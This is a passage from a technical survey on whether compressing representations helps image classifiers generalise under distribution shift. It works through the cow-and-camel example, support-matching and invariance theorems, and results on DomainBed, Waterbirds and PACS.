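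Whatever the outcome of that dispute, none of these bounds covers distribution shift. Each compares performance on a sample with performance on the distribution that the sample came from. The background-only code performs as well on that distribution as on the sample, but it fails when the background no longer predicts the animal. The bounds stay the same when that happens, because all their terms refer to the training distribution.

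### Matching supports across domains

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, proved a theorem about shift itself. They set the problem of sample size aside. A readout learns from unlimited data in one domain, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. Several readouts may fit the source equally well, and nothing in the source data favours one of them, so Ruan and colleagues score a representation by the worst:

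R(Z) = average over pairs (s,t) of [ max over h in H(s) of R^t(h) ].

Here s is the source, t is the target, H(s) is the set of readouts with the lowest possible risk on the source, and R^t(h) is the average loss of readout h on the target.

Their theorem needs these assumptions:

- The best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain where that input occurs. This is a slightly weaker form of covariate shift.
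- Every domain contains every best prediction. In ordinary classification, this means that each label occurs in each domain.
- Any pair of domains may turn up as source and target, inputs and codes are discrete, and the readout may be any function of the code.

Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions. First, some single readout of it must achieve the lowest risk across all domains together that any readout of any representation could achieve. Second, it must have the same support in each domain, meaning that any value it takes in one domain also occurs in all the others. Such representations exist, and a readout trained on one of them in a single source domain does as well on the target as a predictor trained there on the raw inputs.

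The proof starts with a code that minimises risk across domains. All inputs that share a value of this code must have the same best prediction, because merging inputs with different best predictions would reduce accuracy. Each code value therefore has one correct prediction. A readout that is optimal on the source makes that prediction for every value that occurs there, so it is also correct on the target if the target contains only those values. If some value occurs only in the target, the source data do not constrain the readout's prediction for it, and at least one source-optimal readout gets it wrong. One can construct an optimal code by giving two inputs the same value exactly when they have the same best prediction.

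The two-bit image illustrates both conditions if we make the training data more extreme. In training, animal and background now always agree, so only cows on grass and camels on sand occur. In the target domain, they are independent and all four kinds of image are equally common. The table compares the four obvious codes. "Error across domains" is the lowest error that a single readout can reach on an equal mixture of the two domains, and "worst target error" is the highest target error among the readouts that fit the training domain best.

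| What Z keeps | Bits in training | Training error | Error across domains | Same support? | Worst target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1 | 0% | 0% | No | 50% |
| Object only | 1 | 0% | 0% | Yes | 0% |
| Background only | 1 | 0% | 25% | Yes | 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% | Yes | 50% |

If the code keeps both bits, a cow on sand produces a code value that never occurred in training, and the readout may classify it as a camel without raising its training error. Dropping the background bit removes the problem, because a cow on sand then has the same code as a cow on grass.

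Dropping the object works just as well, judging by the training data. The values "grass" and "sand" occur in both domains, so the supports match, and the readout fits the training data perfectly. Only the error across domains shows that this code is worse, and computing that error requires labelled images from the target.

Counting bits in training does not identify the right code either. Each bit determines the other there, so the first three codes all carry exactly 1 bit, and a bottleneck applied to the training data would not favour any of them. On an equal mixture of the two domains, keeping both bits would take 1.811 bits and keeping the object would take 1, so the bottleneck would select the right code, but this mixture again includes the target domain.

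With 90% agreement, by contrast, all four kinds of image occur in training, so a code with both bits already meets both conditions and the theorem gives no reason to discard anything. Support depends only on whether a combination occurs, not on how often. One cow on sand in every million training images would be enough for a readout with unlimited data, though a real network might well treat it as an error. The theorem therefore explains why unseen combinations are dangerous, but it doesn't cover the more common problem of rare ones.

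### Compression asks for more than the theorem does

Supports are hard to measure and to match directly, so one needs a penalty that makes them match as a by-product. One candidate is I(X;Z), the penalty in the information bottleneck. Let D be the domain that an input comes from. Because the encoder sees only the input, the information splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;D) + I(X;Z|D).

I(Z;D) measures how much information the code carries about the domain, and I(X;Z|D) measures how much it carries about the input given the domain. Minimising their sum while keeping everything relevant to the task merges all inputs that have the same best prediction. Each best prediction occurs in every domain, so the code has the same support in every domain.

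That is stricter than necessary, because it also removes differences between inputs within a domain. Suppose each image has a third bit that records whether the animal faces left or right, and both directions are equally common for both animals in every domain. A code that keeps the animal and the direction carries 2 bits instead of 1, but its support is still the same in every domain, and by the theorem it is exactly as good as the 1-bit code. A designer who could remove only the information that distinguishes the domains would lose nothing by keeping the rest, which might be useful for a later task.

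The stricter penalty, on I(X;Z), is easier to apply because it needs only the training images. Penalising I(Z;D) requires knowing which domain each image came from, and large collections from the web do not record that. The stricter penalty still needs images from a wide enough range of domains, for the reason shown in the table.

### No guarantee from the source alone

Ruan and colleagues proved a general version of the difficulty with the background-only code. Their result applies to any method that chooses a representation using only the source, and it compares that representation with a constant one, which gives every input the same code. Under mild conditions, for every target outside the source's support on which the chosen representation beats the constant one, there are infinitely many targets on which it does worse.

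The proof constructs the bad targets. Suppose cows are slightly more common than camels in training, so a readout with a constant code always predicts "cow". If the chosen representation ever does better on unseen kinds of image, its readout must predict "camel" for at least one of them, say a camel on grass. Now take a target where nearly all images are of that kind and their correct label is "cow". The covariate-shift assumption permits this because it constrains only inputs that occur in more than one domain. The constant code is then almost always right, and the chosen representation is almost always wrong.

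Labelling a camel on grass as a cow is a mistake only because we know, from outside the data, that the label names the animal. If every cow in the training images stands on pasture and every camel in desert, labels that named the landscape would divide the images in the same way, and the camel on grass would belong with the cows.

The result counts possible targets without weighting them by likelihood, so it doesn't show that methods usually do worse than a constant. An experiment with PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, gives a sense of how much accuracy can be lost in practice. When the encoder learned from all four domains, readouts trained on one domain averaged 96.7% on the others. When Ruan and colleagues withheld the target domain from the encoder, the average fell to 82.6%, which is a large loss but still far better than a constant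 code would have done.

Captions can supply the missing knowledge without labels, because the people who write them have, in effect, already chosen what to discard. A sketch and a photograph of a dog tend to get similar captions, which rarely mention the exact lighting or the texture of the paper. Ruan and colleagues proved that a code is optimal if its support matches across domains and it keeps as much information as possible about the caption. This result assumes that the captions preserve what the task needs and that every domain gives rise to the same range of captions.

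The usual alternative is to train a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, with different crops or colours. These alterations preserve the label, but a cropped sketch is still a sketch, so they do nothing to bring sketches and photographs together. On PACS, an encoder trained this way reached only 61.7% accuracy on other domains, even with a penalty on information about the domain. Part of this shortfall reflects a weaker encoder, since accuracy within the source domain also fell, from 96.9% to 90.1%. The comparison is cleaner on VLCS, a collection of four photographic data sets, because the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy within the source domain (84.6% and 86.6%). On other domains, accuracy was 57.5% with altered copies and 84.7% when the encoder learned to match images with the same label.

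### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a benchmark of several image data sets, each divided into domains. Experimenters train on all but one domain and test on the one they left out. Ruan and colleagues noted in 2022 that no method designed for shifts between domains had consistently outperformed ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on all the training data.

Their own entry started from CLIP, a model that had learned to match 400 million images with their captions. They froze it, added a small trainable network on top, and trained that network to predict labels while penalising information about the domain. The penalty, a version of I(Z;D), targeted only information that distinguishes domains. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domain. Terra Incognita is the set of camera-trap images collected by Beery and colleagues.

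| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
| Domain penalty, no CLIP | 78.0 | 87.3 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 41.5 |
| Small CLIP, added network | 81.3 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| Small CLIP, added network, domain penalty | 82.3 | 92.0 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 48.8 |
| Large CLIP, unmodified | 80.7 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 36.9 | 52.8 |
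| Large CLIP, added network, domain penalty | 81.6 | 94.9 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| The same, trained on the held-out domain too | 86.8 | 97.2 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from CLIP. The two rows for the small CLIP with an added network isolate the effect of the penalty, which added 1.0 point on average over the five data sets. Without CLIP, the penalty added about half a point. On Terra Incognita, every version of CLIP that had not been trained on the held-out domain did much worse than ordinary training. Ruan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data contained few such images. That would fit their theory, since a code cannot match supports for domains missing from its encoder's training data.

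These figures also depend on how one chooses settings such as the learning rate. For the table, Ruan and colleagues picked the settings that did best on the held-out domain. They argued that the theory calls for some knowledge of the target, but a user facing an unknown domain could not choose settings this way. When they chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, the penalty's average benefit for the small CLIP shrank from 1.0 point to 0.1, and the added network, with or without the penalty, did slightly worse than unmodified CLIP.

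Ruan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to literal lossy compression. They added a network on top of the large CLIP model and trained it on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, with and without a penalty on the entropy of the code. For a deterministic encoder, that entropy equals I(X;Z). They then fitted a linear probe on ImageNet and tested it on seven data sets with naturally shifted images. The penalty improved all seven results and raised their average from 50.0% to 51.3%. It also raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.8% to 74.2%, so not all of the improvement was specific to shift. Unmodified CLIP did better than both versions, with 52.6% on the shifted sets and 75.2% on ImageNet, perhaps because its original training data were of higher quality.

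The benefits are real but small, and the theorem does not predict their size. It describes perfect representations with unlimited data and the worst possible readout. An actual linear probe cannot produce arbitrary outputs for unfamiliar codes, because its weights determine its output for every code. Ruan and colleagues expect that the support condition could be weaker for such restricted readouts.

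### Invariance and its blind spot

A separate line of work starts from linear readouts and from several training domains, which it calls environments. Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed the thought experiment about cows and camels, also proposed a method called invariant risk minimisation. It looks for a representation Φ on which one readout w is simultaneously the best in every training environment:

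minimise the average over e of R^e(w·Φ), subject to w being a minimiser of R^e(·Φ) for every e.

The relation between an unstable feature and the label changes from one environment to the next, so the best use of that feature changes too, and a representation that relies on it should fail the test. For linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of stable features plus noise, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that every solution ignores the unstable features if there are more than twice as many environments as input dimensions and the environments vary enough.

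On some classification tasks the method does no better than ordinary training. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, attributed the difference between tasks to how much information the stable features carry about the label. They call stable features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. If the rest of the input still helps predict the label in some environment, the stable features are only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data sets labelled by people have fully informative stable features, because the labeller looks at the animal and ignores the field. A blurred photograph is an exception, since the labeller may have to guess from the surroundings.

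The two-bit image, which is also their leading example, has a fully informative stable feature. Code cow as 0 and camel as 1, grass as 0 and sand as 1, and consider readouts that answer "camel" when the score

a(C − ½) + b(S − ½)

is positive. Every readout in which a is larger than the absolute value of b labels all four kinds of image correctly. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the background shifts the score but never enough to change its sign. Such a readout has zero error in every environment, whatever the rate of agreement. Zero error is the best possible, so the readout is optimal in each environment and passes the test of invariance. Adding more environments eliminates none of these readouts.

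Their reliance on the background does no harm until the background takes a value outside the training range. Suppose the landscape feature measures how sandy a scene is, and a cow stands in dunes where this feature equals 5. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is −0.5 + 2.25 = 1.75, so the readout classifies the cow as a camel. Only readouts with b = 0 stay correct whatever value the background takes.

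### How minimum entropy picks the stable feature

Ahuja and colleagues use the information bottleneck to break the tie, choosing the readout whose output has the least entropy among all those with low enough error. In the two-bit image with 90% agreement, any readout with a non-zero b produces four different scores, one for each kind of image, and its output carries 1.469 bits. A readout with b = 0 produces only two scores, and its output carries 1 bit. A readout that used only the background would also carry 1 bit, but it would mislabel 10% of the images. Choosing the lowest-entropy readouts among those with zero error therefore selects exactly those that ignore the background.

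The argument requires that animal and background sometimes disagree in training. If they always agreed, each of these readouts would produce two scores and have 1 bit of entropy, so entropy could not distinguish them. The general theorem avoids this case by assuming that, in training, the unstable features equal a linear function of the stable ones plus continuous noise. The noise gives the unstable features some variation of their own, and the bottleneck saves bits by dropping that variation.

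Ahuja and colleagues also proved that, in linear classification, no deterministic method can guarantee success unless the stable features' values in the new environment lie within the support of the training data. Suppose the training values for cows and camels lie on either side of a gap. Many boundaries through the gap fit the data equally well, so if a new environment contains animals with values inside it, no algorithm can determine which boundary is correct. Linear regression doesn't have this restriction, because a linear relation fitted in one region extends to the rest.

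If the stable features do stay within their training support, the outcome depends on the unstable ones:

- When every new combination of stable and unstable features also occurred somewhere in training, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both succeed, even with readouts that use the background.
- When the unstable features take new values, both methods fail. Adding the entropy criterion to either one makes it succeed, provided that the stable features are fully informative.

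Compression therefore helps when the animals are familiar but the surroundings are not. It cannot help with unfamiliar animals, and it is unnecessary when both are familiar. This agrees with Ruan and colleagues' theorem, because a new landscape produces new codes only if the codes include information about the landscape.

Penalising entropy can also speed up learning. In the two-bit image, ordinary training by gradient descent approaches a readout with b = 0, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues compared this with training that adds a penalty standing in for entropy. For 90% agreement and a particular penalty strength, they showed that when penalised training had reduced the ratio of b to a to 0.001, the ratio in ordinary training was still at least 0.09. A penalty might therefore help in practice even where unlimited training would make it redundant.

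### Tests of the entropy criterion

For experiments on real networks, Ahuja and colleagues replaced entropy with variance, which is easier to compute. Low variance limits entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. But shrinking the scale of a score also reduces its variance, without merging any inputs. Success with this penalty therefore does not show that a network has lost information about the background.

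The table gives percentage accuracy in new environments. The cow-and-camel test comes from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. In the coloured-digit tests, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training but not afterwards. The COCO test is built from a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Test | Ordinary training | With variance penalty | Invariant risk minimisation | With variance penalty |
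|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, 3 environments | 58 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Cows and camels, 6 environments | 63 | 98 | 54 | 57 |
| Coloured digits, shape fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| Coloured digits, shape partially informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |

The penalty improved ordinary training on each of the first five tests, in which Ahuja and colleagues treat the stable features as fully informative. The effect was largest on the artificial task that most closely matches the theory. On Terra Incognita the improvement was 6.6 points, but ordinary training's results had a standard deviation of 4.4 between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Combining the penalty with invariant risk minimisation was less reliable. The combination left the cow-and-camel task almost unsolved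 with six environments and made no clear difference on Terra Incognita. For COCO, Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning of the two penalties would help.

The theorems cover only linear models that receive an invertible linear mixture of stable and unstable features. Pixels are a far more complicated mixture. Extending the proof to images would first require recovering the underlying features, and known methods for this rely on strong assumptions about how those features depend on each other. The results on photographs are therefore encouraging, but the theorems Ahuja and colleagues proved do not cover them.

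The assumption about informativeness fails in the task shown in the last row of the table. Some labels are wrong, and colour follows the recorded label, errors included, so in training it carries information about the label that the digit's shape does not. Adding only the variance penalty to ordinary training raised accuracy from 16.8% to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. Invariant risk minimisation reached 67.0% without compression. When stable features leave part of the label unexplained, an unstable feature can be both shorter to encode and more predictive in training, and minimising entropy then favours the unstable feature.

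## Proofs and tests in which compression keeps the wrong feature

Label errors like those in the coloured-digit task can make the information bottleneck rank the background above the animal. To see this in the two-bit image, let the recorded labels be half "cow" and half "camel". The object bit matches the label in 75% of training images and the background bit matches it in 90%, and the two kinds of mismatch occur independently. A balanced bit that matches a balanced label with probability p carries 1 − h(p) bits about it, where h(p) is the entropy of a p to 1 − p split. So

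I(C;Y) = 1 − h(0.75) ≈ 0.189 bits, and I(S;Y) = 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 0.531 bits.

The table compares three codes. In the last column, the correlation is reversed, so the background matches the label in only 10% of images, but the readout is still the one fitted in training.

| What Z keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
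| Both bits | 1.881 | 0.601 | 90% | 10% |
| Object only | 1 | 0.189 | 75% | 75% |
| Background only | 1 | 0.531 | 90% | 10% |

Both one-bit codes keep the same amount of information about the input, but the background code keeps more about the label, so it scores better on the bottleneck objective than the object code at every positive β. Adding the object to the background code keeps another 0.881 bits about the input and another 0.070 bits about the label, which improves the score only when β exceeds about 12.6.

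In this example, keeping both bits would not have prevented the failure. When the animal and background point to different labels, the background is right three times out of four in training, so the best readout follows it. But discarding the animal bit makes this reliance on the background impossible to undo. If the background became independent of the label, a new readout on both bits could use the animal instead and reach 75% accuracy, while one on the background alone could do no better than 50%.

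### Maximal coding rate reduction

Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study a different objective built on lossy coding. Researchers have used it to design networks whose layers each have an explicit mathematical role. Let **Z** be the matrix whose n columns are the codes of the training inputs, each with d coordinates, and let **Z**_y hold only the n_y columns from class y. The encoder maximises

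½ log det(I + (d/nε²) **ZZ**ᵀ) − Σ_y (n_y/2n) log det(I + (d/n_yε²) **Z**_y**Z**_yᵀ).

The first term estimates the number of bits needed to code all the columns together with an error of about ε, and it grows as they spread over more directions. The second term is the average number of bits needed to code each class separately, weighted by class size. Every column must have length one, so scaling up the codes cannot raise the score. The score is high when the codes spread widely overall but stay in a compact subspace within each class. In the ideal solution, the subspaces of different classes are at right angles.

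This does not test discarding information alone, because the objective also encourages variation within each class's subspace. An encoder may therefore score well while keeping much detail that the label does not need.

For their theorem, Zhou and colleagues use the two-bit image with correct labels and a code with two coordinates. One encoder maps the two animals to perpendicular unit vectors, and another does the same with the two backgrounds. If the chosen feature disagrees with the label with probability δ, the score is

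J(δ) = log(1 + a/2) − ½ log(1 + a + a²δ(1 − δ)), where a = 2/ε².

With a = 2 and natural logarithms, the object encoder scores 0.144, the highest score any encoder can reach here. The background encoder scores 0.137 when the background agrees with the label 99% of the time. Its readout has an error rate of 1% in training and 99% after the correlation reverses. More generally, the theorem shows that for any tolerance above zero, there are training environments in which the background encoder comes within that tolerance of the best score, and a target environment in which its error is within the same tolerance of 100%. More data did not help in simulations with at most 0.1% mismatches in training, where the error after reversal stayed at about 99.9% as the sample grew from a thousand to a million images per environment.

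The theorem covers nearly optimal codes. If all four kinds of image occur in training, an encoder with exactly the highest score supports a readout that makes no errors after the reversal. An exact optimum can fail when animal and background always agree in training, but then the test images lie outside the training support. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would find the nearly optimal background encoder. The shift is also extreme. At 99% agreement, a reversal makes mismatched images 99 times as common, so a guarantee for smaller shifts remains possible.

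Noisy labels make the result worse. By the same formula, an object that matches the label 75% of the time scores 0.032 and a background that matches it 90% of the time scores 0.087, so the objective ranks the background encoder well above the object encoder.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to adapt invariant risk minimisation, which looks for one readout that is optimal in every training environment. Their version looks for one linear map of the code that maximises the coding score in every environment. The background encoder passes this test. Its score depends on δ(1 − δ), which is the same whether the background matches the label 99% or 1% of the time, and the best maps are those that keep the two background codes perpendicular. These maps remain the best after a reversal, because the score measures how well separated the codes are, regardless of which label goes with which code.

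### The Waterbirds test and its missing control

Waterbirds is a data set of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Zhou and colleagues used the coding objective to train a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on this data set from random weights, then froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe. On test images with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy was 57.07% for landbirds over water, 10.90% for waterbirds over land, and 46.84% for the two groups combined.

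This is weak evidence about the objective itself, because Zhou and colleagues did not report an ordinary classifier trained under the same conditions and used only one random seed. They also fitted the probe on the skewed training images, so the encoder may have kept the bird while the probe relied on the background.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides a rough control. Its ordinary classifier was also trained on Waterbirds from random weights, but used a larger network, a ResNet-50. Accuracy was 6.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The 10.90% therefore looks typical of networks trained from scratch on this data set, which has only about 4,800 training images. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet raised the worst-group accuracy to 74.9%.

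*ModelDiff* (2022) found a similar effect, with average accuracy rising from 63.9% to 89.1% after pretraining. It also found that networks trained from scratch associated yellow with landbirds, so adding a small yellow square to test images raised the predicted probability of "landbird" by 12%. Pretraining removed that association but introduced another, between landbirds and human faces.

### Few bits and simple functions

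Networks can rely on the wrong feature even if nothing limits the information in their codes. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. A function's simplicity is separate from the size of the code it produces. For example, the animal and the background take one bit each, but working out the animal from pixels may need a much more complicated function than working out the background.

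*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A single cut separates two classes if one has positive values of a coordinate and the other has negative values, but it takes six cuts if the classes alternate in seven bands.

In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial data sets, a single threshold on one coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of several other coordinates predicted it perfectly if its range was divided into seven bands. The networks used only the simple coordinate and reached about 95% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. An information bottleneck would favour a banded coordinate, because one bit from it determines the label and one bit from the simple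 coordinate does not. A network's reliance on a shortcut is therefore not, by itself, evidence against limiting how many bits a representation keeps.

Shah and colleagues found the same bias with images that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four kinds of network relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarially altered inputs removed the bias on their data sets.

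A network's code can retain a feature that its output ignores. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar two-part images, in which the harder bottom half determined the label and the top half was a shortcut. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves conflicted. But when the bottom half was also a digit, a new linear readout fitted on balanced images recovered it with 99% accuracy, compared with 92% from an encoder trained only on the top halves. When the bottom half showed clothing or vehicles, the two encoders did about equally well, so there was no sign that the network had learned anything extra about it. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, the codes represented the bottom half well in all three versions.

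Later work suggests that some of the loss happens inside the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that the earlier blocks of image networks mostly help encode the shortcut, while the later blocks mostly contribute to forgetting the intended feature. Probes at different layers may therefore find different amounts of the intended feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first in a case where the two features again take one bit each. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, which no weighted sum of them can compute, and the shortcut is a third bit that usually agrees with the label. As the number of input dimensions grows and examples that contradict the shortcut become rare enough, the network's accuracy on those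 examples tends to zero, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the label rule without the shortcut. When contradicting examples remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule as well, and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this preference as a kind of compression, but of the labels, not of the input. To send someone the labels of N images they already have, one can send a prediction rule p and then correct its mistakes. The total cost is

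L(p) + N × (average bits needed per label, given p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule's description. In the two-bit image with correct labels and 90% agreement, a rule based on the background leaves 0.469 bits per label to send, and a rule based on the animal leaves none. If the animal rule took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would become the cheaper one after about 21,000 images. With the noisy labels above, the animal rule leaves 0.811 bits per label, so if it is also the longer rule, it never becomes cheaper than the background rule.

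Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured digits, varying how complex and how predictive each feature was. They estimated description lengths from how quickly a network learned each feature. The amount of data at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amount. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

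### Making domains look alike

One can also penalise only information about the domain, as in the DomainBed experiments. A common method trains a second network to predict the domain from the code, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. The designer has labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled data from the target, and hopes that a readout that works on the source will also work on the target once the codes from both have the same distribution.

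Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a counterexample with a single number as input. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. Now let the encoder add 1 to source inputs and subtract 1 from target inputs. The codes in both domains then lie evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but the label is 1 above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. At every point, a readout is wrong in exactly one domain, so

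source error + target error = 1.

A readout that is perfect on the source domain mislabels every target input. The encoder has discarded only which domain an input came from, but the correct label depends on the domain.

Matching also does harm when the mix of labels differs between domains. Suppose half the source images and 90% of the target images show cows. If the codes have the same distribution in both domains, any readout predicts "cow" equally often in both. Its two error rates must then add up to at least 40%, the difference between the proportions of cows. The general bound that Zhao and colleagues proved is

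source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))²,

where d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first distance compares the labels of the two domains and the second compares their codes. In the cow example with identical codes, the bound is only about 7%. Zhao and colleagues noted that it is not always the tightest possible.

The support-matching theorem avoids this problem because it does not require code values to be equally common in each domain.

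Zhao and colleagues ran tests on three digit datasets with different mixes of labels. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten training steps and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops one fix, matching the distributions within each class. Without target labels, this requires first estimating which target inputs belong to which class.

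The difficulty remains with several labelled training domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) extends the bound to that case and shows that strong matching raises the loss on the training domains when their label proportions differ. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the strength of the penalty from 0 to 10 on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on the unseen domain was highest at 0.01. At 10, a probe could distinguish the domains only slightly better than chance, but accuracy on the unseen domain had collapsed.

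### Ways to identify the stable feature

Defenders of compression can answer that a designer should supply the missing information about which features are stable. Varied training environments can supply it. In the noisy-label example, suppose a second, equally large training environment has a background that matches the label in 50% of images instead of 90%. The background then matches in 70% of all images and carries 0.119 bits about the label, so the one-bit bottleneck keeps the object. If the background matched in 70% of the second environment, it would match in 80% of all images and carry 0.278 bits, and the bottleneck would keep the background. A method that compares environments could still detect the problem, because the correct probability of "camel" given sand falls from 90% in the first environment to 70% in the second, while the probability given that the image shows a camel is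 75% in both.

Varied training environments can also give a network more features to learn that are specific to those environments. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to their digits, using a different set of patterns in each environment. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mostly on the digit's shape. With more data, they learned the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but would be useless in an unfamiliar environment.

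Augmentation, or training on altered copies of each image, can break a correlation directly. If a designer pastes each animal onto a random background, the background carries no information about the label, and the bottleneck keeps the object's 0.189 bits. The designer has to know which alterations leave the label unchanged. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) shows that the choice of alteration strongly affects what the code keeps. In its experiments on artificial scenes, the background's colour was almost impossible to recover from the code after training with colour distortion (a score of 0.01), but could be fully recovered after training with large crops (1.00). On Waterbirds, *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reported that augmentation raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 80.7%.

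The third kind of help is knowledge of the target. In the same 2022 comparison, a method that used the background labels to minimise loss on the worst group reached 91.4%. A designer who knows the shortcut can also penalise its use, but *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that the learned features can still contain information about the shortcut afterwards, especially when it is correlated with other inputs.

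Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new readout on a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% with the pretrained encoder, and from 6.9% to 53.9% with the one trained from scratch. When they trained every layer from scratch on the same images, accuracy was only 35.6%. Fitting a new readout works only if the encoder has kept information about the bird, so it is more likely to work with codes that discard less.

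## Experiments that add a bottleneck to a network

Nothing limited the information in Kirichenko and colleagues' encoders, so their success with new readouts doesn't show what a limit would have done. To find out, experimenters compare similar networks trained with and without a bottleneck. On large image data sets, moderate compression usually improves results by a point or two. The reason is harder to establish, because adding a bottleneck usually also adds noise, an extra layer or a force that pulls codes together.

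### Noise and a price on bits

A narrow layer of real-valued units does not limit bits by itself. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used noise instead. For each input, their encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the readout receives a random draw from it. If the Gaussians for two inputs overlap, the readout cannot reliably tell the inputs apart. But the encoder could learn to shrink the spread to almost nothing, so training also charges for information. It minimises the average of

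−log q(y|z) + β D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)],

where q is the readout, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and r is a fixed standard Gaussian. The first term is the readout's loss on the label. The average of the divergence equals I(X;Z) plus the mismatch between r and the overall distribution of codes, so it may overstate the information but never understates it. A larger β now means stronger compression, the reverse of its role in Tishby and colleagues' formula.

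Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, attributed several failures of robustness to networks that retain too much information about their training data. His objective charges only for information that the label does not account for:

min β I(X;Z|Y) − I(Y;Z).

Because Z depends only on the input, I(X;Z|Y) equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z). The objective is therefore the ordinary bottleneck objective with a weight of 1 + 1/β on label information, and it can fail in the same way. In the earlier example with noisy labels, setting β = 1 favours a code that keeps only the background.

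In practice, the two methods differ in how they estimate the penalty. Fischer's uses a separate reference distribution for each label. Suppose a code for the two-bit image has one coordinate for the animal and one for the background, each with a mean of −2 or 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a single standard Gaussian as the reference, the penalty is about 2.9 bits for each coordinate, although neither can carry more than 1 bit. With one reference per label, centred on the average code for that label, the penalty for the animal coordinate is zero, because all cows have the same mean. The penalty for the background coordinate is about 1 bit, because one cow in ten stands on sand and its code is far from the cow average. The encoder can reduce this penalty by moving the codes for grass and sand closer together, until the noise hides the difference.

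Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, changed a standard classifier only slightly. They added Gaussian noise of fixed size to the layer before the readout and penalised the squared distance between each code and a learned average for its class. The penalty tightens the clusters, and because the noise stays the same size, tighter clusters also carry less information during training. They switched the noise off for testing, which removed the limit on information. Adilova and colleagues varied β in the same objective to produce some of the networks they used to compare information with clustering.

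### Bottlenecks in classifiers trained with labels

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck reduced a small network's error from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best networks kept between 10 and 100 bits per image. The usual alternatives did slightly worse, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) analyses label smoothing as a form of bottleneck too, but does not argue that it performs better than the other methods.

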